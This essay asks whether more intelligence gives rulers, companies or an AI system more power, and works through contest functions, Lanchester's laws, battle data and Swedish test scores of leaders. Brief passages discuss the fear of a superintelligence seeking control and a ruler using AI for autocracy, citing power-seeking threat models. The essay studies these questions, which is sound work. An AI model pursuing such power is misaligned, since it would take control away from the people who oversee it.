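# Whether More Intelligence Would Give Dictators and Corporations More Power

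## The argument and the terms it uses

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much power a mind gains by becoming more intelligent. Some expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, to get its way against any human opposition. Others reply that power over the world grows more slowly than intelligence, money or manpower. As evidence, they point out that presidents and billionaires are not the most intelligent people alive and, despite their power, still fail at things they badly want.

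The argument uses Vladimir Putin, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos as examples. Putin, the president of Russia, commands a nuclear-armed state and its secret services, but the invasion of Ukraine he ordered in 2022 did not bring down its government. Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. The blogger Noah Smith, in *Only fools think Elon is incompetent*, credits him with incredible feats of organisation-building, whatever his IQ, but Musk has not sent anyone to Mars. Bezos founded the retailer Amazon, and his rocket company, Blue Origin, has long trailed SpaceX despite his fortune.

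### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The most powerful people are not the most intelligent people.
2. The most powerful people already command many clever people and vast resources.
3. They still fail to get things they want.
4. Therefore what stops them is not a lack of intelligence.
5. Therefore a far more intelligent actor would gain much less power than many people fear.

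The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the first step. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. He notes that physicists do not run the world, and he attributes power to the authority and trust that let one person get a great many others to work with them.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus uses Putin as a test case for the second and third steps. Elkus concludes that intelligence doesn't make even the dictator of a great state better at bending other people to his wishes, and that overconfidence can make him worse at it. He also cites the American public health community, which had enormous collective brainpower and computing power during the Covid-19 pandemic but could not get the public to wear masks, a far smaller task than taking over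 the world.

Katja Grace makes a related point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022). She argues that companies are already large, power-seeking systems that do things far beyond any individual and whose goals do not match humanity's, yet people keep the resulting problems more or less under control. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the American and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company. If that is right, a head of state is a better test of the argument than a billionaire.

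The first three steps are fairly easy to accept, but the fourth does not follow from them without a further premise. The clever people who work for Putin or Musk all have human intelligence, so these men's failures show at most that more human intelligence would not have helped. The failures do not show what a different order of intelligence could have done. A leader may also ignore his clever advisers, in which case the decisions that matter are still made without enough intelligence.

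The fifth step also assumes that the obstacle would remain however intelligent the actor became. In support, Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and theorem proving, but that there is only limited reliable information from which to predict societies, markets and the weather. Extra reasoning about them therefore brings diminishing returns, and he thinks computation alone is unlikely to confer anything near omniscience. He argues from the nature of the problems and does not measure how fast the returns fall.

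*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes a version of the argument that also covers owners of AI. In this version, a superintelligence only gives advice, and a villain uses it to make a vast fortune. Money also has diminishing returns, so the fortune would not buy world domination, and political power would not secure it either. According to the survey, though, domination still seems possible if advanced technology makes power unequal enough.

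### Why the definition of intelligence matters

Patel's essay begins with a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Putin close behind. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

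If intelligence is defined as success in getting one's way, the first premise is false by definition, and nobody can ask how fast power grows with intelligence, because the two are the same quantity. Patel also considers the opposite extreme, where intelligence means manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes in the head. That definition makes the first premise almost too easy to establish. It also leaves out much of the thinking a politician does, such as judging whom to trust or guessing what a rival will do next.

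*Intelligence* here means the ability to learn, reason, predict and plan, whether or not it leads to success. A driver who works out the quickest route but is then delayed by an accident has still planned well. The definition includes reasoning about people, so a shrewd negotiator counts as intelligent even if she can't do algebra.

*Power* is the ability to bring about what one wants in the world, including against opposition. A landlord who can raise the rent over a tenant's protests has power over that tenant. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as "normal technology", define power more briefly as "the ability to modify one's environment". They regard power as what is at stake, and intelligence as a hard-to-define concept that has confused the debate. The definition used here adds opposition because Putin's difficulty in Ukraine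 is that other people act to counter the changes he tries to make.

*Resources* are the money, people, equipment, energy and legal authority an actor can use. For a builder, they would be the van, the crew, the overdraft and the planning permission. Legal authority counts as a resource because a president can do things by signing an order that a private person can't do, however clever.

### Kinds of limit

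A *physical limit* is a bound set by the laws of nature, which no plan or invention can cross. For example, bringing a litre of water from room temperature to the boil takes about 335 kilojoules of heat, and no kettle design can reduce that amount. People who expect a great deal of superintelligence can accept such limits. *The Power of Intelligence* assumes a superintelligence with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that is still bound by physical laws.

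A *movable limit* is set by present technique, time, materials, institutions or other people, and somebody could shift it. For example, a river stops a walker until someone builds a bridge. Someone facing a limit can easily confuse the two sorts. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), an imagined chimpanzee feels safe from humans at the top of a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

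A *binding limit* is the limit that stops an actor first, so relaxing any other limit changes little. A restaurant with one small oven will not serve dinner faster by hiring waiters. The blogger Curtis Yarvin, in *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, makes the same point about thought with an example from the physicist Richard Feynman. The task is to estimate the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which nobody has seen. A brilliant machine might study his relatives' portraits and DNA and guess better than any person could, but the Emperor's doctor could measure the nose with callipers and be more accurate every time. The binding limit here is access to the nose. Whether intelligence can help gain that access is a separate question, since a cleverer machine might do so by befriending the doctor.

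### Sublinear, diminishing and capped

People who say that intelligence has "diminishing returns" often run together three different claims.

Growth is *sublinear* when doubling the input less than doubles the result. Two cooks in a cramped kitchen make more meals than one, but not twice as many. *Elasticity* is the percentage change in the result for a one per cent change in the input. A café that spends 10 per cent more on advertising and sells 3 per cent more coffee has an elasticity of about 0.3. An elasticity below 1 means sublinear growth. If the elasticity stays at some value *a*, doubling the input multiplies the result by 2 to the power *a*. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input therefore increases the result by about 41 per cent.

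An input has *diminishing returns* when each further unit adds less than the one before, though it may still add something. For example, a student's fifth hour of revision teaches her less than her first. A result is *capped* when no amount of input can raise it above some limit, just as a full bucket can hold no more water.

None of these guarantees the others. A pensioner who receives £1,000 a month and earns £10 an hour from part-time work gains the same £10 from every hour, so her returns do not diminish. Yet doubling her hours from 50 to 100 raises her income only from £1,500 to £2,000, which is sublinear. A trader who pays £200 for a market pitch and takes £300 has £100 left. If doubling his stock raises his takings only to £420, the second batch has brought in less than the first, but he has £220 left after rent, more than twice as much as before. Diminishing returns can therefore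 occur alongside faster-than-linear growth when an actor must clear a threshold before getting anything, as an army must before it takes a city.

The difference between diminishing and capped matters most for the argument about AI. In the table, *x* is the input and every rule starts from a result of 1.

| Rule | Input × 2 | Input × 100 | Input × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, √*x* (elasticity 0.5) | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 |
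| Logarithm, 1 + log₁₀ *x* | 1.30 | 3 | 7 |
| Ceiling at 2, 2*x*/(1 + *x*) | 1.33 | 1.98 | just under 2 |

All three rules are sublinear and show diminishing returns. They are hard to tell apart when the input doubles, but if it grows a millionfold, one actor becomes a thousand times as powerful and another less than twice as powerful. Knowing that returns diminish is therefore not very informative unless one also knows the shape of the curve and how far along it the actor will move.

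Yarvin's essay shows how easily diminishing returns can be confused with a ceiling. He starts from diminishing returns, places today's smartest people "close to the top of this curve", and concludes that there is no AI risk. But a curve of diminishing returns can keep rising without limit, as the square root does. His conclusion requires a ceiling, or at least a very flat curve, and the example of the Emperor's nose establishes one only for questions where the necessary facts are unavailable.

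The essayist Gwern makes a different objection in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Even if extra computing power adds less and less intelligence, a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionately large rewards. A runner who is one per cent faster than her rivals may win nearly every race and nearly all the prize money. Her gain in speed is still tiny, so whether returns diminish depends on which result one measures.

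### What hangs on the answer

One fear is that an AI system will seek control for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor split this fear into two causal steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They argue that people who worry about superintelligence see no hope of blocking the first step, so they focus on alignment, the attempt to make a system's aims agree with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. Their approach has considerable merit if power grows slowly with intelligence, but otherwise almost everything depends on getting the aims right.

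The other fear is about a ruler or company that owns such a system. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) complains that talk of malicious superintelligence and killer robots has overshadowed political and economic dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, lists AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that fast progress would bring.

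The argument is more reassuring about an AI system acting on its own than about a ruler who uses one. Suppose, for illustration, that power equals the square root of intelligence multiplied by the square root of resources, and that a ruler's present intelligence, resources and power are all 1. An AI system with a hundred times his intelligence and a ten-thousandth of his resources has 10 × 0.01, or a tenth of his power, which is reassuring at least until the system gathers more resources. But if the ruler can use that intelligence with the resources he already has, his own power rises tenfold, which is rather alarming even though the rule is sublinear.

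### The opposing view and the questions to ask

A counterargument is that intelligence gave humans their power over every other species. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith credits a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, deducing and cooperating, which together with inherited culture and technology let people transform the world. He sees no sign that these abilities are near a hard limit, since the brain is limited by cell count, energy and signalling speed in ways that an artificial system need not be. Patel thinks intelligence matters more to the fortunes of nations than to those of individuals, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else.

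Both sides can cite true facts about powerful people, so the facts have to be put to work on a particular actor with a particular aim. A judge of the claim should ask, in this order:

1. What does this actor want, who opposes it, and what would count as having more power?
2. How has the power of such actors grown with their resources?
3. How has it grown with intelligence, among individuals and among groups?
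4. Which limit binds, and is it physical or movable?
5. If the limit lies in other people or in uncertain events, how far could better thinking predict or steer them?
6. What changes if the actor can copy its intelligence many times over?

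## Measuring how power grows with resources

To determine whether a ruler or a company gets less than twice the power from twice the resources, one needs a numerical measure of power. The usual measures are wealth, territory, votes and the chance of winning a conflict, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same actor.

### Choosing a measure

Wealth is the easiest measure of power to count and probably the worst. Because wealth is a resource, measuring a billionaire's power by his fortune guarantees that measured power grows in proportion to resources, which can hide sublinear growth in his actual power. Suppose two collectors want the same painting and both double their fortunes. The price may well double and the same collector still get the painting, even though both would measure as twice as powerful.

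How fast territorial gains grow with an army's size depends on whether they are measured by distance or area. Suppose an army pushing inland from a port needs four times the men to advance twice as far. The distance it covers grows as the square root of its size, which is sublinear. But the area of the semicircle it holds grows as the square of the distance, so four times the men hold four times the land, which is linear growth. However, measuring by area gives a square kilometre of desert the same weight as a square kilometre of the enemy's capital.

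A party's voting power can stay the same over a wide range of seats and then jump. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a 100-seat parliament. No party has a majority, but any two together do, so the party with 2 seats has as much power to form or bring down a government as a party with 49. Yet a party that went from 49 seats to 51 would have complete control.

A chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so it must eventually level off as resources grow, even if extra resources remain as useful as ever. An actor with a 60 per cent chance, for example, cannot double it, whatever it spends. Odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, have no such ceiling. Going from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent hardly changes the chance of winning, but it multiplies the odds by about ten and cuts the risk of defeat to a tenth, which would matter a good deal to a dictator who expects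 to be killed if he loses.

### The contest function

A *contest function* is a formula giving each side's chance of winning from the effort each puts in. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the most common version:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here *x* is one side's effort, *y* is the rival's, and *m* sets how decisive an advantage in effort is. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies such formulas to wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns, and notes that *p* can be either the chance of winning or the share of the prize won. When *m* is 1, the contest works like a raffle, where each side's chance equals its share of the tickets. With a larger *m*, the side that puts in more effort wins more reliably.

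The table fixes the rival's effort at 100. Its last column gives the percentage-point gain from ten more units of effort when *m* is 3.

| Effort | Chance, *m* = 1 | Chance, *m* = 3 | Gain from 10 more units, *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 33% | 11% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 7.1 |
| 200 | 67% | 89% | 1.4 |
| 400 | 80% | 98.5% | 0.1 |

When *m* is 3, a challenger who doubles its effort from half the rival's to parity more than quadruples its chance of winning, from 11 to 50 per cent. A leader who doubles its effort from twice the rival's to four times raises its chance only from 89 to 98.5 per cent. Under the same formula, then, power grows sublinearly with resources for the leader but not for the challenger.

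Returns start to diminish before growth becomes sublinear. Hirshleifer shows that, when *m* is above 1, each extra unit of effort adds more than the last until effort reaches ((*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1))^(1/*m*) times the rival's. For *m* = 3, that is about 79 per cent of the rival's effort, where the chance of winning is one in three. The elasticity of the chance of winning, *p*, is *m*(1 − *p*), which for *m* = 3 stays above 1 until *p* reaches two thirds, at about 126 per cent of the rival's effort. Between 79 and 126 per cent, returns are therefore diminishing, but 1 per cent more effort still raises the chance of winning by more than 1 per cent. The odds of winning, by contrast, rise eightfold with each doubling of effort when *m* = 3, whether one is ahead or behind.

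When *m* is 1 or less, returns diminish from the first unit. How power grows with resources therefore depends heavily on *m*, which can be estimated only from data about real contests of the relevant kind.

Hirshleifer's own preference is for a different formula in many cases, one that depends on the difference between the two efforts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here *e* is about 2.718 and *k* has the same role as *m* did before. The curve is steepest when the two sides are equal, and a side that makes no effort still keeps something. He thinks Tullock's ratio suits open battlefields where both sides are well informed, while the difference form suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and victors who get tired.

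The two formulas give different results when both rivals grow by the same factor. Suppose two rivals put in 110 and 100 units of effort, and both then increase their effort tenfold. Under the ratio form with *m* = 3, the leader's chance of winning stays at 57 per cent. Under the difference form with *k* = 0.04, it rises from 60 to 98 per cent. If the ratio form is right, a ruler whose country grows no faster than its enemies gains no power over them.

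### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester offered a reason why an advantage in effort should count more than proportionally in gunfire. He assumed that every soldier can aim at any enemy, so each side loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If a force of 1,000 faces an equally good force of 500, the larger force kills twice as many men per minute as the smaller one, out of a group half the size, so the smaller force shrinks four times as fast in proportion to its numbers.

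Let *b* and *r* be the numbers of Blue and Red fighters, all of equal quality. Blue loses men at a rate proportional to *r*, and Red at a rate proportional to *b*, so *b*² − *r*² stays constant throughout the battle. If the 1,000 fight the 500 to the end, √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, survive, so the larger force destroys the smaller and loses only about 134 men. Lanchester's *square law* generalises this by defining a force's strength as the quality of its individual fighters times the square of their number.

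Numbers therefore matter more than quality. A force outnumbered three to one needs fighters nine times as good to be an even match. In Lanchester's own example, a machine-gunner does as much damage as sixteen riflemen but can replace only four of them, because he lasts a quarter as long when the enemy aims at him all the fire it would have spread over four men. In hand-to-hand fighting, each man faces one opponent and the extra men have to wait, so strength is quality times numbers. The same *linear law* holds for unaimed fire into an area.

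The Strategist's *Geek of the week* illustrates the square law with simulations by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of an air war between China and the combined forces of the United States and Taiwan. The American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as the Chinese ones. But Chinese missiles hit their bases, and on the first day China flew about 3.7 times as many sorties. Under the square law, the American and Taiwanese aircraft would have had to be 13.7 times as effective to offset that, and China won many of the simulations. The results depend on the designers' assumptions, so they illustrate the law but hardly test it.

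Even within Lanchester's model, the choice of measure matters. As Hirshleifer points out, the stronger side is certain to win, so the chance of victory jumps from 0 to 1 at parity, which is what the contest function gives as *m* goes to infinity. By that measure, a general who already outnumbers an equally good enemy two to one gains nothing from reinforcements. But doubling his force from 2,000 to 4,000 against an enemy of 1,000 would more than halve his losses in a fight to the finish, from 268 men to 127.

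### How well the law fits real battles

Lanchester's equations have fit combat data poorly. *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), from the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, counts nine tests on data sets the institute built. Outside researchers ran eight of the tests without the institute's knowledge. None of the nine established the square law, and the linear law did little better.

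The most informative of these data come from the Battle of Kursk in 1943, for which daily German and Soviet losses are available. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews the attempts to fit them. Fit is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in losses that a model accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every day. Counting only the troops who fought on each day, Lucas and Dinges got an R² of 0.62 for the linear law, 0.29 for the square law, and 0.54 for a "log law", in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

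Lucas and Dinges then split the battle into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, defending against a counterattack or withdrawing. The scores of all three laws rose to around 0.8. But a model that ignored troop numbers and used the average losses of each phase also scored 0.8, so troop numbers added almost nothing once the phase was known.

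In the same data, Pincombe and colleagues found that the more the Soviets outnumbered the Germans on a given day, the more men they tended to lose for each German lost, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law predicts the opposite. For most of the battle, the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was also unrelated to how many Germans were in action, although every Lanchester model assumes that more soldiers means more shooting. One explanation is that commanders send more men where they expect heavier losses, which makes large numbers look like a cause of casualties. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it accounts for the whole result.

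Data from other battles also give the square law little support. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently fitted better than the others. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from that entire campaign and rejected both the linear and the square law. The battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 was long the best evidence for the square law because, according to The Dupuy Institute, an early study by Engel found that the law matched American casualties reasonably well. But *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tests the square law on Iwo Jima and Kursk and reports that the law often does worse than guessing the average.

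The law is best read as describing a firefight in which every soldier can shoot at any enemy. It explains why a side's strength can grow faster than its numbers, but it doesn't justify using an exponent of 2 for whole wars, let alone for politics or business.

### When intelligence and resources grow together

Each input can have a sublinear effect while the two together do not. Suppose power follows the rule

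P = A · I^0.6 · R^0.6

where *I* is intelligence, *R* is resources and *A* is a constant. Doubling either input alone multiplies power by 2^0.6, about 1.5. Doubling both multiplies it by 2^1.2, about 2.3, which is faster than linear. For a tenfold increase the figures are about 4 and 16. What counts is the sum of the two exponents: above 1, joint growth is faster than linear. The 0.6s here are invented, and nobody has measured such exponents for rulers or companies. But the example is enough to show that "power is sublinear in intelligence" and "power is sublinear in resources" could both be true and still give little comfort about an actor whose intelligence and resources rise together.

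The records of powerful people are a poor guide to that case. They all rely on human intelligence, so comparing them reveals very little about the exponent on *I*. The exponent on *R* is also hard to estimate. If richer organisations also hire abler people, a study that measures only resources will include some of the effect of intelligence in its estimate. In the example above, if intelligence rises by 0.5 per cent with each 1 per cent of resources, such a study would find an elasticity of 0.9, when the true figure for resources alone is 0.6.

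In the extreme case, neither input can substitute for the other, and power equals the smaller of the two. Adding to the larger input then has no effect. A researcher who varied only the larger input would find that power hits a ceiling, but power would rise past it if both inputs grew.

There is some evidence that armies work partly in this way. Beckley (2010) observes that most studies treat military power as a direct product of material resources, such as the defence budget, the size of the forces or gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. According to The Wilson Quarterly's (2010) account of his argument, an undeveloped country can spend heavily on its army and still be no match for a rich one, because it lacks the tools and the educated leaders to use the money well. Democracy and Western culture appear to make armies stronger, but when Beckley held GDP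 per person constant, they no longer explained differences in military power. This is evidence that development as a whole matters, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from better thinking and how much from better roads and factories.

Beckley treats the American defeat in Vietnam, the obvious counterexample, as an exception. The contest function suggests one reason for such exceptions. Its *x* and *y* are the efforts the two sides commit, and a state may commit only a fraction of what it has. Hirshleifer works an example with the difference form in which two equally capable sides value the prize at 400 and 100. The side that values it more commits about 66 and the other commits nothing, so the first side takes 93 per cent of the prize, a result that comparing their total resources would not predict.

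### Net resources, distance and elections

A state also cannot commit the resources it needs to sustain itself. Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that gross indicators such as population and GDP are misleading for this reason, and that a better measure subtracts a country's liabilities from its assets. He thinks this measure reveals weaknesses in countries such as China.

Suppose one country produces 1,000 a year and needs 900 of it to feed, police and administer a large population. Another produces 500 and needs 300. The first is twice as strong by gross output, but it has only 100 to spare for a conflict, while the second has 200. If the second keeps winning, a historian who ranks countries by gross output will wrongly conclude that resources bring little power, because he is counting resources that weren't available for the conflict. Gross output can also make resources seem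 to bring more power than they do. If the first country's output grows by 10 per cent and its needs stay the same, its spare resources double, so its power could grow much faster than its GDP.

Distance also uses up resources. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding described a *loss-of-strength gradient*, meaning that a country can bring less of its strength to bear the further away the target is. Suppose an army loses half its effective strength with every 1,000 kilometres, and the defender is as strong as the army is at home. With *m* = 3, the army's chance of winning is 50 per cent at its own border, 11 per cent at 1,000 kilometres and 1.5 per cent at 2,000. Bases closer to the target make the gradient shallower, so an empire that seems to have reached its limit at such odds can move that limit outward. Boulding thought that cheap transport, aircraft and missiles were making distance matter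 less, though others dispute this.

Elections raise the same difficulty as the Battle of Kursk, because candidates spend most when they are in trouble. Imagine a senator who spends $1 million in a quiet year and wins 65 per cent of the vote. Six years later she faces a strong opponent, spends $5 million and wins 52 per cent. Comparing the two races suggests that the extra $4 million lowered her share of the vote by 13 points, although without it she might have lost her seat. To measure the effect of the money, a researcher needs spending that varies for reasons unrelated to how close the race is, for instance by sending leaflets to randomly chosen districts. Comparing totals can't show what a rich donor such as Musk gets for his political spending either.

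### Common errors

A common error is to average over leaders and challengers. Suppose that in a set of contests with *m* = 3, half the actors are level with their rivals and half put in four times as much effort as theirs. Ten more units of effort gain the first group 7.1 percentage points and the second 0.1. The average, 3.6, describes neither group. A government that relied on it would worry too little about a company just catching up with its competitors, and too much about what an established giant would gain from a little more money. Anyone who applies a published elasticity to a particular actor should first check how that actor compares with its rivals.

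Another error is to measure the gain from a single contest and ignore that power brings further resources. Suppose two rivals start with resources of 110 and 100, and in each round they divide a prize of 50 according to the contest function with *m* = 3. Each commits all its resources in every round and uses none of them up. In the first round the leader gets a seemingly modest 57 per cent of the prize. After ten rounds it has 465 and its rival has 245, and it takes 87 per cent of the next prize. The leader faced diminishing returns within every round, yet its lead grew from 10 to 90 per cent.

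Whether a lead grows in this way depends on *m*. If *m* = 1, each side's winnings are proportional to what it already has, so the leader stays 10 per cent ahead for ever. If *m* is below 1, the rival slowly catches up.

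## Measuring how power grows with intelligence

Intelligence has no obvious unit, so doubling it has no clear meaning, unlike doubling an army's size or a company's budget. This makes it hard to define "sublinear in intelligence."

### IQ has no natural unit

An intelligence quotient (IQ) shows how a person ranks against other people. Test-makers set the average at 100 and space the scores to form a bell curve with a *standard deviation* (a measure of spread) of 15 points. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, and about 2 per cent score more than two above it. A woman with an IQ of 130 has therefore outscored about 98 per cent of people, but she is not 1.3 times as intelligent as the average person, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

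The spacing of points on an intelligence scale is only a convention, so anyone can change the shape of a curve of power against intelligence by relabelling the axis. Suppose that power doubles with every 15 points of IQ. The table shows four people on three scales of intelligence, all of which rank them in the same order.

| IQ | Scale B | Scale C | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 115 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
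| 130 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 145 | 8 | 64 | 8 |

Power grows exponentially with IQ, linearly with scale B, and as the square root of scale C, which is sublinear. All three scales describe the same people, so a claim that power grows slowly with intelligence means very little without a named scale.

Some findings, such as a plateau, hold whatever units are used. If people with an IQ of 140 have no more power than people with an IQ of 120, the curve between them is flat on every scale. But a gentle slope may just reflect the choice of units.

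### Compute and error rates as scales

For AI systems, one alternative is *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Compute has a true zero, and a company can buy twice as much of it. But an AI system's success rate on a given task tends to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so each equal step along that axis multiplies compute by the same factor instead of adding the same amount.

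Whether power grows less than proportionally with compute depends on how many IQ points a tenfold increase in compute adds. Suppose again that power doubles with every 15 points. If ten times the compute adds 25 points, power rises about 3.2-fold, an elasticity of 0.5. If it adds 50 points, power rises tenfold and the elasticity is 1. If it adds 100, power rises a hundredfold and the elasticity is 2. Nobody has a good measurement of how many points it adds, partly because AI systems are much better at some kinds of test question than at others.

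The error rate is a third possible scale. Going from 90 to 99 per cent correct cuts errors to a tenth, and so does going from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Error rates can be used to compare a person directly with a machine, but only on one task at a time. The lowest possible error rate also depends on the task, since even a superintelligence would guess a fair coin toss wrong half the time.

### The insurance example

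Error rates give the clearest numerical argument for sharply diminishing returns. Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays $1,000,000 if a disaster strikes, and the customer will pay at most $100,000 for it. If the insurer is 90 per cent sure the customer is safe, its expected payout is $100,000 and it makes nothing on average. At 99 per cent, the expected payout falls to $10,000, a saving of $90,000. Going to 99.9 per cent saves another $9,000, and the next step saves $900. Each tenfold cut in the error rate is worth only a tenth as much as the one before.

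The arithmetic is right, but the example covers a single task, on which the insurer can never gain more than the $100,000 the customer pays. Real forecasters can apply the same skill to other customers and other kinds of risk.

The example also leaves out rivals. Suppose one insurer can identify customers who are 99 per cent safe, and a second can identify those among them who are 99.9 per cent safe. To break even on those safest customers, the first must charge at least $10,000 and the second only $1,000. The second can therefore charge $9,000, win all of them and make $8,000 on each, leaving the first with the riskier ones. If the two forecasts improve to 99.9 and 99.99 per cent, the second insurer's profit per customer falls to $800, but it still wins all the safest customers. Returns diminish if one measures power in dollars per policy, but not if one measures it as the ability to beat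 a competitor.

Long plans can reverse the result. The table compares the insurance policy with plans in which every step must succeed, errors are independent and nobody can correct a mistake.

| Accuracy per step | Saving on the policy | Success of a 100-step plan | Success of a 1,000-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | $90,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | $9,000 | 90% | 37% |
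| 99.99% | $900 | 99% | 90% |

For the 100-step plan, the second improvement in accuracy helps more than the first. For the 1,000-step plan, the first improvement barely helps and the third helps the most. Real plans allow for some correction, so the effect is usually weaker. But the same improvement in accuracy can bring diminishing or increasing returns, depending on the task.

### The test scores of leaders

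The best data on how intelligent powerful people are come from Sweden, whose army used to test nearly every young man at about 18. The test covered problem-solving and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and scores ran from 1 to 9. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. Psychologists also interviewed the men who did well enough on the test and gave them a leadership score based on traits such as maturity, perseverance and emotional stability.

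In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman convert the cognitive scores into standard deviations above the average man. The table shows their figures alongside the leadership scores and earnings from the original study.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |
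| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 staff | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 676 |

In IQ terms, the average head of a large firm would score about 113 and the average doctor about 118. The figure for members of parliament is 0.7 in the data for 2011, but Dal Bó and colleagues get 0.84 when they pool the elections from 1991 to 2010.

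The data support the first premise of the argument, that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. They also show that powerful people are well above average in intelligence, and more so at higher ranks. In the pooled data, the average cognitive score rises from 5.6 for men who stood for a local council and lost to 6.0 for councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Family background explains less than half of the difference, since the gap in scores between elected politicians and their siblings is 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

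Barak and Edelman note that jobs with the longest planning horizons pay more but go to people with lower cognitive test scores, which fits their view that extra intelligence adds little to long-range planning. But the table only shows who gets these jobs, so it can't tell us whether people with higher scores do them better. Medical schools select on exam results far more than voters do. If voters chose surgeons, the average surgeon would probably score lower, but patients would still be better off with a clever one.

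Firms have more reason than voters to look for ability that makes money, and larger firms do have cleverer chief executives. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. Chief executives' average cognitive score was 6.0 in small companies and 7.2 in companies with more than 10 billion kronor of assets, about $1.2 billion. The median chief executive at these large companies outscored 83 per cent of men, which is a high score, but about one man in six did at least as well.

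Estimates based on where executives studied are higher. Adams and colleagues cite Wai's estimate, in which 38.6 per cent of the heads of America's 500 largest companies had attended colleges whose entry scores probably put these executives in the top 1 per cent of ability. In Sweden, only 17 per cent of large-company heads were in the top 4 per cent. The Swedish figure is a better guide because it comes from a test that each man took, while a place at a famous college may also reflect parents' money.

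Non-cognitive ability, as judged by the army's psychologists, was the best predictor of becoming a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. In the resulting formula, a centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 of an IQ point. These results count against Patel's suggestion that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract reasoning than with height, especially since the test of abstract reasoning was the most predictive component of cognitive ability. But a dictator's rise may depend on quite different traits from a Swedish chief executive's.

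How people gain power also seems to matter. Among firms of similar size, heirs who ran family firms scored 0.27 standard deviations below the heads of non-family firms. A family choosing among its own children has fewer candidates, as does a ruler who prefers loyal aides to able ones. Founders also scored below the heads of non-family firms, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But the typical founder in the sample ran a small company, so this is weak evidence about Musk or Bezos.

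### What the executives' scores imply

The executives' average score can be turned into an estimate of how closely intelligence and success are linked. Imagine ranking everyone on whatever mix of traits gets people to the top of large companies, with luck and family connections counted as part of the mix. Suppose the executives are the top one in 1,000 on this ranking and that both the mix and the test scores follow bell curves. The top one in 1,000 average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the mix. If the correlation between the mix and the test scores is *r*, they should average *r* × 3.37 on the test. Their actual average is 0.85, so

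r = 0.85 / 3.37 ≈ 0.25

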